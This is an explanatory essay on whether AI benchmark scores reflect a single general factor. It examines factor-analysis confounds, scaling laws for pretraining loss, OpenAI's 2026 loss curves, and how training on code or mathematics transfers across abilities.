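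Researchers also have to decide how many factors to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and keep only the factors larger than those chance would produce. *One Capability or Many?* applies this to a set of economic benchmarks. The largest factor has a size of 9.53, where 1 is the variance of a single test, and factors from random data rarely exceed 1.79. The second factor, at 0.91, is well within the range of chance. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor accounts for almost 70 percent of the variance, but up to three pass the same check. A dominant factor is well established in such data, but the number of smaller factors varies with the tests.

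### How two generations of models can produce a factor

A factor this strong can appear even if the abilities are unrelated. Suppose a researcher tests four old models and four new ones on coding, law and chemistry.

| Model | Coding | Law | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old A | 30 | 30 | 50 |
| Old B | 30 | 50 | 30 |
| Old C | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Old D | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| New A | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| New B | 60 | 80 | 60 |
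| New C | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| New D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Among the old models, the good coders are no better at law than the bad ones. All three correlations are exactly zero, and the same is true among the new models. Yet if the researcher analyses all eight together, every pair of tests correlates 0.69:

1. Within each generation, every score is 10 points above or below the generation's average, which gives a variance of 10² = 100.
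2. The old models average 40 and the new ones 70, so each generation lies 15 points from the overall average of 55. This adds 15² = 225 to the variance of each test, for a total of 325.
3. A generation that is 15 points up on one test is 15 points up on the others too, so the covariance of any two tests is 225.
4. The correlation is 225 / 325 = 0.69.

The one-factor model fits these scores perfectly. Each test has a loading of √0.69, or 0.83, and the factor accounts for 69 percent of the variance, close to what Ilić and Gignac found. But the factor measures only which generation a model belongs to. Its share of the variance depends on how far apart the generations are, and would be 20 percent with a gap of 10 points and 90 percent with a gap of 60.

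The scores also don't show why the new models are better. Their developer may have used ten times as much computation, which raised all three abilities by 30 points. Or it may have hired a separate team for each subject, with each team adding 30 points through methods that didn't help with the other two. The scores would be the same in both cases, but only in the first would the developer have found a single lever that improves all three abilities.

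### Removing the effects of date, size and reasoning

Researchers can look for this effect in real data by subtracting the average improvement over time. On Krakauer's five main benchmarks, release date alone accounted for 47 to 72 percent of the differences in scores. When he removed the trend, the leading component's share fell from 90 to 77 percent, and all ten correlations between benchmarks remained positive. So, unlike the eight models in the example, real models that are good for their age on one benchmark tend to be good for their age on the others. However, models of the same age still differ in size, training data and budget, and any of these could be responsible.

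The "fall" in Krakauer's title refers to the share of variance explained by the leading component among models released at about the same time. This share was 92 percent for seven models released from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 percent for seven from the following six months. The models' scores on his general factor rose steadily even as this share fell. He attributes the decline in the share to developers specialising, for instance in code or in long chains of reasoning.

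Seven models are too few to be sure of that, and a narrower range of overall ability could also explain the result. If the later models had differed half as much in overall ability, with everything else unchanged, the share would have fallen from 92 to about 75 percent. Such a narrowing is quite possible, since the average score had risen from 59 to 80 percent, leaving less room for scores to differ. Krakauer also reports a share of 64 percent for later models on four benchmarks, but he had only four such models, and he accepts that his data cannot confirm a second factor.

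His evidence for trade-offs is weaker still. After he subtracts the leading component from the scores, most of the remaining correlations are negative, with an average of −0.24, and he concludes that a gain in one ability comes at the expense of another. But the subtraction would produce a similar average in almost any data. The five benchmarks contribute nearly equally to the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to nearly zero, with positive ones offset by negative ones. When the remainders vary about equally, their average correlation must be close to −1/4.

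Kearns argues that the general factor is largely a stand-in for size, measured by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). Size accounts for 47 percent of the differences in the dominant factor, but controlling for it only lowers the average correlation between puzzles from 0.64 to 0.48. Scale also includes the amount of training. A small model trained on a lot of text can beat a larger one trained on little, so some of the remaining correlation probably reflects differences in training.

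Kearns also built a statistical model that takes size into account. In that model, the dominant factor split into three, with 41, 36 and 14 percent of the shared variance. Kearns takes this as a sign that size had created the illusion of a single factor. However, the model also used rescaled scores, which stretch the differences near the top and bottom of the range. Rescaling the scores without accounting for size split the factor in almost the same way, into 41, 37 and 14 percent. Whether these puzzles have one dominant factor therefore depends partly on how a researcher scales the scores.

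Beaty and colleagues tested whether their creativity factor only reflected reasoning ability. They measured fluid reasoning with analogies between letter strings from scrambled alphabets, which are hard to solve by recalling familiar patterns. Reasoning correlated 0.55 with creativity. After they removed the effect of reasoning, scores in the six creative domains still agreed closely, and a standard index of agreement, on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.96 to 0.91.

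This control cannot remove all of the influence of reasoning, because a single test measures reasoning imperfectly. It also leaves in most of the effect of model size, which correlated 0.69 with creativity among the 42 models whose size is public. An experiment by the same researchers is better evidence that creativity and reasoning can vary separately. Telling 18 models to be creative instead of effective raised their creativity scores about four times as much as switching on extended reasoning did in ten other models.

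### Related models and overlapping benchmarks

Many of the language models on public leaderboards are modified copies of the same few base models, so they are not the independent draws from a population that statistical tests usually assume. A hundred versions of one base model are closer to one observation than to a hundred. For this reason, *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, which covers more than 1,500 models on six benchmarks, treats the base model as a common cause of the scores and controls for it. Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates partly by comparing the models' names, which will miss related models with different names.

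Models from separate companies resemble one another too. Krakauer's 39 models come from a few organisations, and he notes that developers train on overlapping collections of internet text and tune their models to do well on known benchmarks. A company that wants a good reputation will try to raise its scores on all the popular benchmarks at once, much like the developer with three teams. Kearns doubts that language models form a population, because companies may release only the ones that do well in internal tests, and the mix of models changes quickly.

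The benchmarks also overlap. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests come from MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, and three of those draw on the same set of elementary mathematics questions. Their three tests of knowledge correlate at 0.98 or 0.99, so they are practically one test counted three times. Haznitrama and colleagues interpret their factor partly as a sign that current benchmarks are redundant. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, benchmarks often test abilities other than those they are meant to measure. If a law test and a chemistry test both depend mostly on careful reading, scores on the two will correlate even if knowledge of law and knowledge of chemistry do not.

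The choice of tests makes little difference to *g* in people, but it may matter much more in models. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten recent models an image version of the pattern puzzles in Raven's Matrices, and the scores had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' averages on standard benchmarks. With so few models this is only a hint, but it suggests that the general factor is strong partly because researchers test models mainly on text. Ilić and Gignac likewise warn that their factor may be inflated because none of their tests measured spatial ability.

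### Adding systems of other kinds

All these analyses cover only language models, which share one basic design. A broader sample of AI systems would look very different, because chess programs beat every human player but cannot answer a question about law, and driving software cannot play chess.

Suppose the researcher in the example adds a chess test, on which all eight language models score 20, and eight chess programs that score 100 on it and 0 on every other test. Coding and chess will then have a correlation of about −0.9. The correlation between coding and law will rise from 0.69 to 0.95, because the chess programs fail at both. Adding driving software and a driving test will produce more negative correlations. There is no longer a positive manifold, and so no general factor in Spearman's sense, even though the language models have not changed.

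A general factor therefore describes a group of systems, not any single system. This is a problem for Gignac and Szodorai's proposal, which Ilić and Gignac discuss, to define artificial general intelligence by the positive manifold instead of by a level of ability. Under that definition, whether a language model counts as generally intelligent could depend on whether the sample also included chess programs.

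The lack of a general factor in the wider group would not rule out a single lever either. More computation might improve chess programs, driving software and language models, even though each is useless at the others' tasks.

### Causes that a builder can set

Psychologists have to guess at the possible causes of *g*, but the developer of a language model has chosen most of the possible causes of a general factor in language models, from the number of parameters to the post-training, and can change them. In the example with two generations, the developer could check its records to see whether one change raised all three scores or three teams raised them separately.

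Ilić and Gignac found that model size correlated 0.54 with their general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. But the larger models in their sample may also have had better data or more experienced developers, so the effect of size can't be determined from scores alone. Measuring it requires experiments that vary size while holding everything else about training fixed.

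Developers can also test more specific claims about how abilities depend on one another. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* infers from the scores of existing models that general problem-solving improves the ability to follow instructions, which in turn improves mathematical reasoning. If this is right, training a model only to follow instructions better should raise its mathematics scores, while training it only on mathematics should do little for its ability to follow instructions. A developer could train one copy of a model each way and compare them.

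## Scale as a lever on many abilities at once

Researchers have trained hundreds of networks to measure the effects of scale directly. More parameters, text and computation make a language model better at predicting text, by amounts researchers can largely calculate in advance. Most of the model's other abilities improve too. Scale is therefore the best candidate for a lever in AI, although it improves these other abilities much less evenly than it improves text prediction.

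### Intelligence as an ordinary concept

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defended the idea of intelligence as one thing in a 2023 essay, *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned the Bitter Lesson*. A critic on Twitter had complained that arguments for an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a Platonic essence, something that exists apart from any particular skill. Alexander replied that they need intelligence to exist only in the fuzzy way that most concepts do. His case runs roughly as follows:

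1. Ordinary concepts pick out traits that tend to go together. "Strength" is useful because people with strong arms usually have strong legs, even if some do not.
2. Intelligence is a concept of this kind. For example, scores on the mathematical and verbal halves of the SAT, an American university entrance test, correlate at 0.72.
3. Engineers who treated intelligence as one general thing, and gave a single large network more data and computation, have built better AI than engineers who worked on each skill separately.
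4. So it makes sense to speak of machines becoming more intelligent, and of those machines building more intelligent ones.

The first two steps establish only a summary. Step 3 is better evidence for a lever because it is about what happened when engineers changed something.

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton (2019), a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from seventy years of AI research that general methods that make use of computation work best in the end, by a large margin. He attributed this to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to work as if they will always have the same amount, so they improve their programs by adding human knowledge. Then computation becomes far cheaper, and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. One of Sutton's examples is chess, where the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search,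 to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game.

Sutton also held that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", as quoted in *The bitter lesson of AI research*. He advised programmers to build in only the methods that can discover this complexity. Robin Hanson agrees that minds are complex but concludes that there is no one place to improve them, whereas for Sutton that place is the method of discovery.

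Sutton's chess example also shows a gap in step 3. Massive search made the chess program better only at chess. A method can be general in the sense that engineers can apply it to many problems, one at a time, without ever producing a single machine that improves at all of them together. Alexander needs evidence of a method that does produce such a machine.

### Different architectures, one resource

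A LessWrong writer who replied to Alexander accepts that a single number is useful for comparing people, or GPT-2 with GPT-4, but doubts that one number can describe all AI systems, since their architectures can be very different. The writer imagines a "football quotient" that combines a written test with a match. The two scores probably correlate among people, but GPT-4 would do very well on the test and couldn't play in the match, while a trained monkey might do the reverse. The writer also cites Voyager, a program that used GPT-4 to play Minecraft by writing code. It mined diamonds but could not build a house because it had almost no vision. The writer concludes that anyone who wants systems that do more than predict words should keep separate scores for abilities such as memory, vision and movement.

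The commenter who suggested neuron design as a cause of the human *g* wrote that AI systems may have no general factor apart from the raw amount of computation, but that this is a huge exception. In the commenter's view, computation and the efficiency of the software that uses it could have the role in machines that neuron design has in people. The commenter attributed most of the previous twenty years' progress to growth in data and computation, and pointed out that recent models had gained abilities by growing, without engineers adding a component for each ability.

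Both are right, but about different groups of systems. More computation can improve almost any chess program, robot or language model, but only the one that uses it. An hour of computing for a chess program does nothing for a robot. Within a single language model, an hour of training may improve chemistry, law and coding together, and experiments can test whether it does.

### The scaling law for loss

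In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others, working with OpenAI, published plots in which loss on unseen text falls as a power law in computation, data and parameters, as the podcast CoRecursive describes them. In a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by a fixed factor, for instance halving it for every hundredfold increase. Jordan Hoffmann and others at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and in 2022 they fitted this formula to the results:

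loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of text fragments used in training. The first term, 1.69, is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model trained on infinite data, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text.

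For a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion fragments of text, N^0.34 is about 1,148, so limited size adds 406.4 / 1,148 = 0.35 to the loss. D^0.28 is about 766, so limited data adds 410.7 / 766 = 0.54. The loss is 1.69 + 0.35 + 0.54 = 2.58. Each row of the table has ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text as the row above, which takes about 100 times as much computation. The last column converts the loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next fragment.

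| Parameters | Fragments of text | Computation (first row = 1) | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1 | 2.58 | 8% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 100 | 2.13 | 12% |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 10,000 | 1.91 | 15% |
| 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1,000,000 | 1.80 | 17% |

The first hundredfold increase in computation lowers the loss by 0.45, the second by 0.22 and the third by 0.11. Tamay Besiroglu and others later found mistakes in how the DeepMind team estimated the constants, but the gains shrink slightly faster with the corrected constants. According to Epoch AI, a research group, developers have multiplied the computation behind frontier language models by about five every year since 2020, while the cost of training has grown 3.5-fold a year. At that pace, a hundredfold increase in computation takes almost three years and raises the cost of training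 about 36-fold, while lowering the loss by half as much as the previous hundredfold increase.

Developers can partly escape this by using computation more efficiently. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using different combinations of public model designs and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. They measured how much less computation a model needed to reach the same average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, six years of better data had cut the requirement by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better designs by 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of roughly 44. Patel and Han warn that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have room to learn from almost anything. They also think the main value of the newer designs was to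 make very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't measure.

### Models that differ only in scale

The formula predicts loss, but a lever has to raise abilities. The Pythia models, released in 2023 by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, are useful for testing whether size does this because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters and were all trained on the same text in the same order. From the smallest model to the largest, accuracy at supplying the last word of a passage rose from about 19 to 70 percent, and accuracy on easy science questions rose from about 38 to 70 percent. On a test of logical reasoning called LogiQA, however, even the largest model did no better than guessing.

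DeepMind compared two much larger models subject by subject. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion fragments. Chinchilla used about the same computation, but had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion fragments. The formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher and 1.94 for Chinchilla. On MMLU, a collection of exam-style questions, Chinchilla averaged about 68 percent and Gopher 60. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the 57 subjects, equally well in two, and worse in four, including formal logic and college mathematics. The gain came from changing the balance between model size and training data, which has no equivalent in teaching a person.

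The comparison also shows that scale is more than one quantity. Chinchilla had fewer parameters but was trained on more text, so if scale meant parameters alone, scaling down would have made the model better. The best balance between parameters and data also depends on the ability. In 2025 Nicholas Roberts and others found that answering factual questions benefits more from extra parameters, which give a network room to store facts, whereas writing code benefits more from extra data. Scale therefore resembles total cholesterol in that two ways of raising it by the same amount have different effects. But one kind of cholesterol causes heart disease, whereas both ways of raising scale improve most abilities.

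Few developers train many large models just to compare them, so Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto looked for what they called observational scaling laws in existing models. In 2024 they collected benchmark scores for about 100 public models and found that one principal component captured about 80 percent of the variation. Within a family of models, meaning models of different sizes that one developer trained in much the same way, this component rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of the training computation. Families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computation into capability. Developers can set the amount of training computation, so they control something that moves together with the main component.

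Their data are still observational and predate the models that reinforcement learning has changed most. Also, when most of the differences between models come from scale, the tests that respond most to scale will have the highest loadings. Gains from more scale will then be roughly proportional to the loadings, so the test of proportional effects will appear to support a single underlying ability even if there is none.

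### How one objective improves many parts

Training explains how scale can have broad effects without any such ability. After each batch of text, the algorithm works out how the loss would change if one parameter rose slightly while the others stayed the same. It does this for every parameter and then changes each one by

change in wᵢ = −η × ∂L/∂wᵢ

where wᵢ is the parameter, *L* is the loss, ∂L/∂wᵢ is how steeply the loss rises with that parameter, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. A network with 100 billion parameters therefore gets 100 billion separate corrections at each step, all calculated from one number.

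A network could have two unconnected halves, one that predicts legal text and one that predicts code, with a loss that is the average of the two halves' losses. Each correction to a half would improve only that half's ability. If the developer doubled the size of both halves and the amount of both kinds of text, both abilities would improve. A researcher who tested many such networks of different sizes would find a strong correlation between law and code, and a general factor, even though the two halves share nothing.

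Real networks do share parts between tasks, which probably makes the effects of scale broader. Legal text and code, for example, both require a model to keep track of names, follow conditions and notice contradictions with earlier lines. But scale would have broad effects even without shared parts, because the developer's lever is the amount of training and the size of the network, and it acts on each part separately, like the process in Thomson's model that raises all 1,000 elements together. The finished network therefore need not contain a parameter or component that amounts to its intelligence.

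OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, takes a similar view of the whole industry in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He thinks that most of the techniques in modern AI are only "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large amount of text, though he grants that from a distance the field may look like older software, with a separate technique for each capability. Pachocki's view is almost the opposite of Hanson's. Thousands of modules may well exist inside the network, as Hanson expected, but engineers don't have to build or improve them one by one, because the training algorithm acts like the module in the earlier example that trains the other 999.

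### Abilities that do not follow the loss

Loss is related to abilities, but only loosely. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and others found that models of different sizes, trained on the same mixture of text, did about equally well on a range of tests when they had reached the same loss. On some of the tests, though, no model did better than chance until its loss fell below a certain level.

Arithmetic in GPT-3 is a well-known example of an ability that improves late as models grow. OpenAI trained eight versions on the same amount of text. The second largest, with 13 billion parameters, could add or subtract two-digit numbers only about half the time, while the largest, with 175 billion, hardly ever made a mistake. Rylan Schaeffer and others argued in 2023 that many such jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten digits and counts as correct only if every digit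 is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 50 to 90 percent, its share of correct answers rises from 0.1 to 35 percent. At 99 percent per digit, it reaches 90 percent. The skill improves steadily, but a developer who scores only whole answers will see almost no progress and then a sudden jump.

Other jumps may be real. Eric Michaud and others at MIT proposed in 2023 that a network learns very many separate skills, roughly in order of how often they help to predict text. If a few skills are common and most are rare, the average loss will fall along a smooth power law even though the network learns each skill suddenly. On this account, many unrelated abilities would together produce a smooth curve, so a smooth curve is not evidence of a single ability.

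Some abilities get worse with scale. In a contest to find such cases, one task asked models to finish a famous saying with an unusual word, for example to end "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavier". Larger models predict text better and had learned the saying better, so they were more likely to ignore the instruction and write "fonder". On several of the contest's tasks, even larger models did better again, so a decline over one range of scale does not have to continue.

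Researchers would like to forecast such results from small models before paying to train a large one. Nicholas Lourie and others re-examined published data in 2025 and found that scores on individual tests followed a predictable trend in only 39 percent of cases. Small changes in how researchers set up the comparison could alter the trend completely. Later that year, Jakub Krajewski and others at Apple had more success forecasting accuracy directly from computation, without first predicting the loss. They kept the ratio of training text to parameters fixed, and a simple curve fitted well on several common benchmarks for models of up to 17 billion parameters.

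These two results are compatible. More computation usually helps, but each ability improves along its own curve, which is easier to find when the rest of training stays the same. That may be good enough for a developer who wants a generally better model, but it is a problem for anyone who needs to know whether a particular ability, such as designing better networks, will improve as fast as the others.

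### The loss records of 2026

Until recently, outsiders could study scaling only in public models. In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's own base models, the networks produced by pretraining. OpenAI reports log-perplexity, which is another name for the same average loss, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. Raschka notes that it measures prediction, not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it tracks what people can do with the models.

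OpenAI tested 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a post for the evaluator METR, fits two straight lines to the results. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. The probability that OpenAI's models typically assign to the correct next fragment of code therefore used to rise by about 2 percent a year, and now rises by about 17 percent a year.

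A steady increase in computation cannot produce this bend, because the scaling law predicts that gains will slow down. OpenAI must have scaled up faster than before, made its training more efficient, or both. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then solved its problems, applied the research that had piled up and used computing power it already had. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model of about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If gw is right, the steep line reflects a period of catching up and may not last. That seems at least as likely as a lasting change of pace, since the steep part of the record covers less than a year.

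The measurements have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that the test sample is small and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact, though the blog's author doubts it. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into fragments. Suppose a passage has 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.40, for a total of 100. If a new method splits the same passage into 200 longer fragments, a model that predicts it equally well will have the same total loss but an average of 0.50. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the record could hide progress between those two models.

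The period when loss barely fell is evidence against treating loss as a complete measure of ability. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, which is almost three years older. Over those years OpenAI's models improved a great deal, almost entirely through post-training, including the reinforcement learning that produced reasoning models, which write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but capability scores of 127 and 149 respectively.

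Those scores look like values on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, about 147 for o3. If so, the 22-point gap equals roughly a year and a half of progress at the 14 points a year that the best models have gained since reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a sudden jump in general measures of ability and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Developers therefore have at least one powerful way to improve models without changing pretraining loss.

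Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, notes the same limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but stresses that it doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

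### Falling loss and breadth

Loss is an average, so it can fall for different reasons. Suppose a developer's test text is 80 percent ordinary prose, 15 percent code and 5 percent chemistry. The average loss will fall by 0.03 if the loss on each falls by 0.03, if the loss on code alone falls by 0.20, or if the loss on chemistry alone falls by 0.60. Lowering the average loss to a given level therefore has no single effect on abilities. The levers are the things a developer changes to lower the loss, and the loss only measures the result.

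A broad expansion of model and data together will probably lower all three, as it did for most subjects in the comparison of Gopher and Chinchilla, but a change in the mixture of training text may not. A model trained on more code will predict code better, whether or not it has improved at chemistry. Patel and Han declined to compare their models by loss on a fixed text for a related reason: they were varying the training text.

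OpenAI's record covers only the company's own code. The steep fall in loss since February is strong evidence that its base models have become better at predicting that code. Whether they have improved as much at law or medicine depends on how OpenAI lowered the loss, which the curve doesn't show. Lorica observes that lower losses have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, but the same models also had more and better reinforcement learning, so pretraining cannot explain all of these advances. Predicting code is one type of task, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn that excellent performance on one type does not justify assumptions about others.

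Even within code, the average loss doesn't show which predictions improved. Most fragments of a program are easy to guess, such as closing brackets and names that have already appeared. Suppose 50 fragments in every 1,000 depend on understanding what the program is for, and a better model doubles the probability it gives to those, from 10 to 20 percent. The average loss falls by only 0.035, which is about a year and a half of progress at OpenAI's old rate. A slight improvement on all the brackets could lower the loss by the same amount and be worth very little. The shrinking gains in the scaling table therefore don't prove that abilities also improve more slowly, because small reductions late in training may come from the hardest and most valuable predictions.

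Don't Worry About the Vase quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A developer could learn more about breadth by publishing a separate loss for each kind of text, and each base model's scores on varied tasks before any post-training. Ability in fields that people seldom write about would still be hard to measure. If plumbing makes up one fragment in 100,000 of the test text, a model could become hopeless at plumbing with hardly any change in the average loss.

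## How far gains from data and training methods spread

Besides increasing scale, developers can improve a model with better training text, a better learning algorithm or extra training on mathematics, and researchers have measured how widely some of these improvements spread. Training on one subject often helps with others, but which subjects benefit depends on the model, and some abilities often get worse. Better algorithms seem to help with a wider range of tasks, although few experiments have compared their effects task by task.

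### Changing the training text

Developers add computer code to a model's training text partly because they hope it will improve reasoning in general. Early results were mixed. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) describes one study in which code helped models keep track of changing objects, and another that found no benefit on tests inspired by cognitive psychology. In a third, models got worse at answering questions when researchers removed the code, but this also reduced the total amount of training text, which may explain some of the loss.

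*At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code did better on reasoning tasks than a 13-billion-parameter model trained without code, although most of the tasks had nothing to do with programming. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compares four versions of each of 14 base models. Two of the four versions had extra training that included code. The best version was one of these two on 64 percent of language tasks, not far above the 50 percent expected by chance.

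If the total amount of training text is fixed, adding code means removing other text. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) reports results for billion-parameter models whose training text was 25, 35 or 45 percent code. The share of code correlated −0.94 with accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday scenes continue, and −0.77 with accuracy on PIQA, which covers handling physical objects, but +0.51 with accuracy on SIQA, which covers social situations. Three shares of code are too few to show how large the effects are, but a change that helps one kind of common sense and harms another is not a general improvement.

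Factual questions favour larger models and code favours more data. The training text in the experiments could explain this difference, since it was 58 percent factual documents and only 20 percent code. To test this, *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of code from about 11 to more than 80 percent, and varied the share of factual text similarly. Even when the two skills had equal shares of relevant text, the best model for facts was larger than the best model for code. The researchers suggest that facts are harder to compress. A network can reuse the rules that programs follow, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's.

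Adding code also lowered the loss on code by more than moving to the next larger computing budget did with the original mixture. The choice of text can therefore strongly affect a chosen ability. Better selection could have broader effects by raising the quality of every kind of text. Patel and Han's twelvefold saving from better data may be an example, but they measured it by an average over ten benchmarks, which doesn't show how evenly the gain spread.

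### Training on one subject and testing on others

Post-training gives cleaner evidence, because researchers can train a base model on a single subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues did this in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), using about 47,000 mathematics problems to train copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. One copy learned by imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another wrote its own solutions and received a reward for each correct answer. The table gives some of the scores, in percent.

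| Test | Base model | After imitation | After rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Questions about a passage, in conversation (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |

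Training one copy of a model with rewards for mathematics raised its scores on all twelve of the researchers' tests, eight of which were outside mathematics. Training another copy by imitation lowered its scores on seven of the tests. If every model behaved like the reward-trained copy, practising mathematics would be a lever for improving most abilities.

Gains do not spread the same way in every model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used rewards to train the same Qwen model and Gemma-3-12B on much the same problems. Qwen improved on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics and Gemma on four, and each got worse on the rest. Planning scores rose by 11.8 points in Qwen and fell by 4.3 in Gemma, while scores for using software tools fell in Qwen and rose in Gemma. Gemma may have had less to gain because Google had already post-trained it to answer questions.

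How far gains spread also depends on the subject. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models on 3,000 problems from one of six fields at a time. The models readily improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they practised something else. They improved much at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting a program's output only when they practised the same field. The researchers think the first three improve easily because pretraining has already covered them well. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a smaller Qwen model likewise gained about 20 points on a mathematics test whichever subject it practised, while its logic and puzzle scores rose mainly with practice in the same subject.

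A model trained mainly on one field can be extremely uneven. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on all six fields and compared it with one that other researchers had trained from the same base, mainly on mathematics. The mathematics model solved 47.5 percent of AIME problems, while the mixed model solved 34.9 percent. On zebra puzzles, in which clues determine who lives in which house, the mathematics model scored 0.5 and the mixed model scored 45.2. Training on harder problems can also narrow the benefit. Keeping only the harder mathematics problems raised a smaller model's AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 percent, but lowered its score on an easy programming test from 82.3 to 73.1.

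Transfer between mathematics and programming is often lopsided. According to *ROSS* (2026), further mathematics training improved Qwen3.6-35B on every programming and instruction test measured. Further programming training raised two of the model's mathematics scores but lowered a third. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) finds the same imbalance when models learn to pick the best of several candidate answers.

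Some apparent transfer is only practice at answering in the form a test expects. Huan and colleagues measured the Qwen base model at 10.7 percent on a planning benchmark, while Cheng, Huang and colleagues measured the same model at 54.3 percent on the same benchmark. After reward training on mathematics, the two teams' models scored 65.4 and 66.1 percent. The measured gain in planning was therefore about 55 points for the first team and 12 for the second.

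*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) helps separate gains in reasoning from gains in answer format. After a small Qwen model learned to find counterexamples to mathematical statements, its accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose from 13 to 65 percent. On GSM8K, a set of school problems that the base model already answered in the right format, accuracy rose only from 83 to 88 percent. GSM8K left less room for improvement, but the smaller gain probably better reflects how much the model's reasoning improved.

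### Why imitation and rewards spread differently

In imitation, the algorithm raises the probability of every word in another author's solution, including turns of phrase that have nothing to do with getting the answer right. In reward training, it raises the probability of the model's own successful attempts. In a common method called GRPO, the strength and direction of the push on each attempt depend on

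advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose the model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58, so the algorithm makes solutions like the successful ones more likely and solutions like the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

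Reward training can therefore build only on what the model already does occasionally. In the *Primitives and Paths* (2026) experiments, reward training helped only models that could already reach some correct solutions. When researchers first used examples to teach a model how to combine simple steps, it began to produce correct solutions, and reward training then brought large gains.

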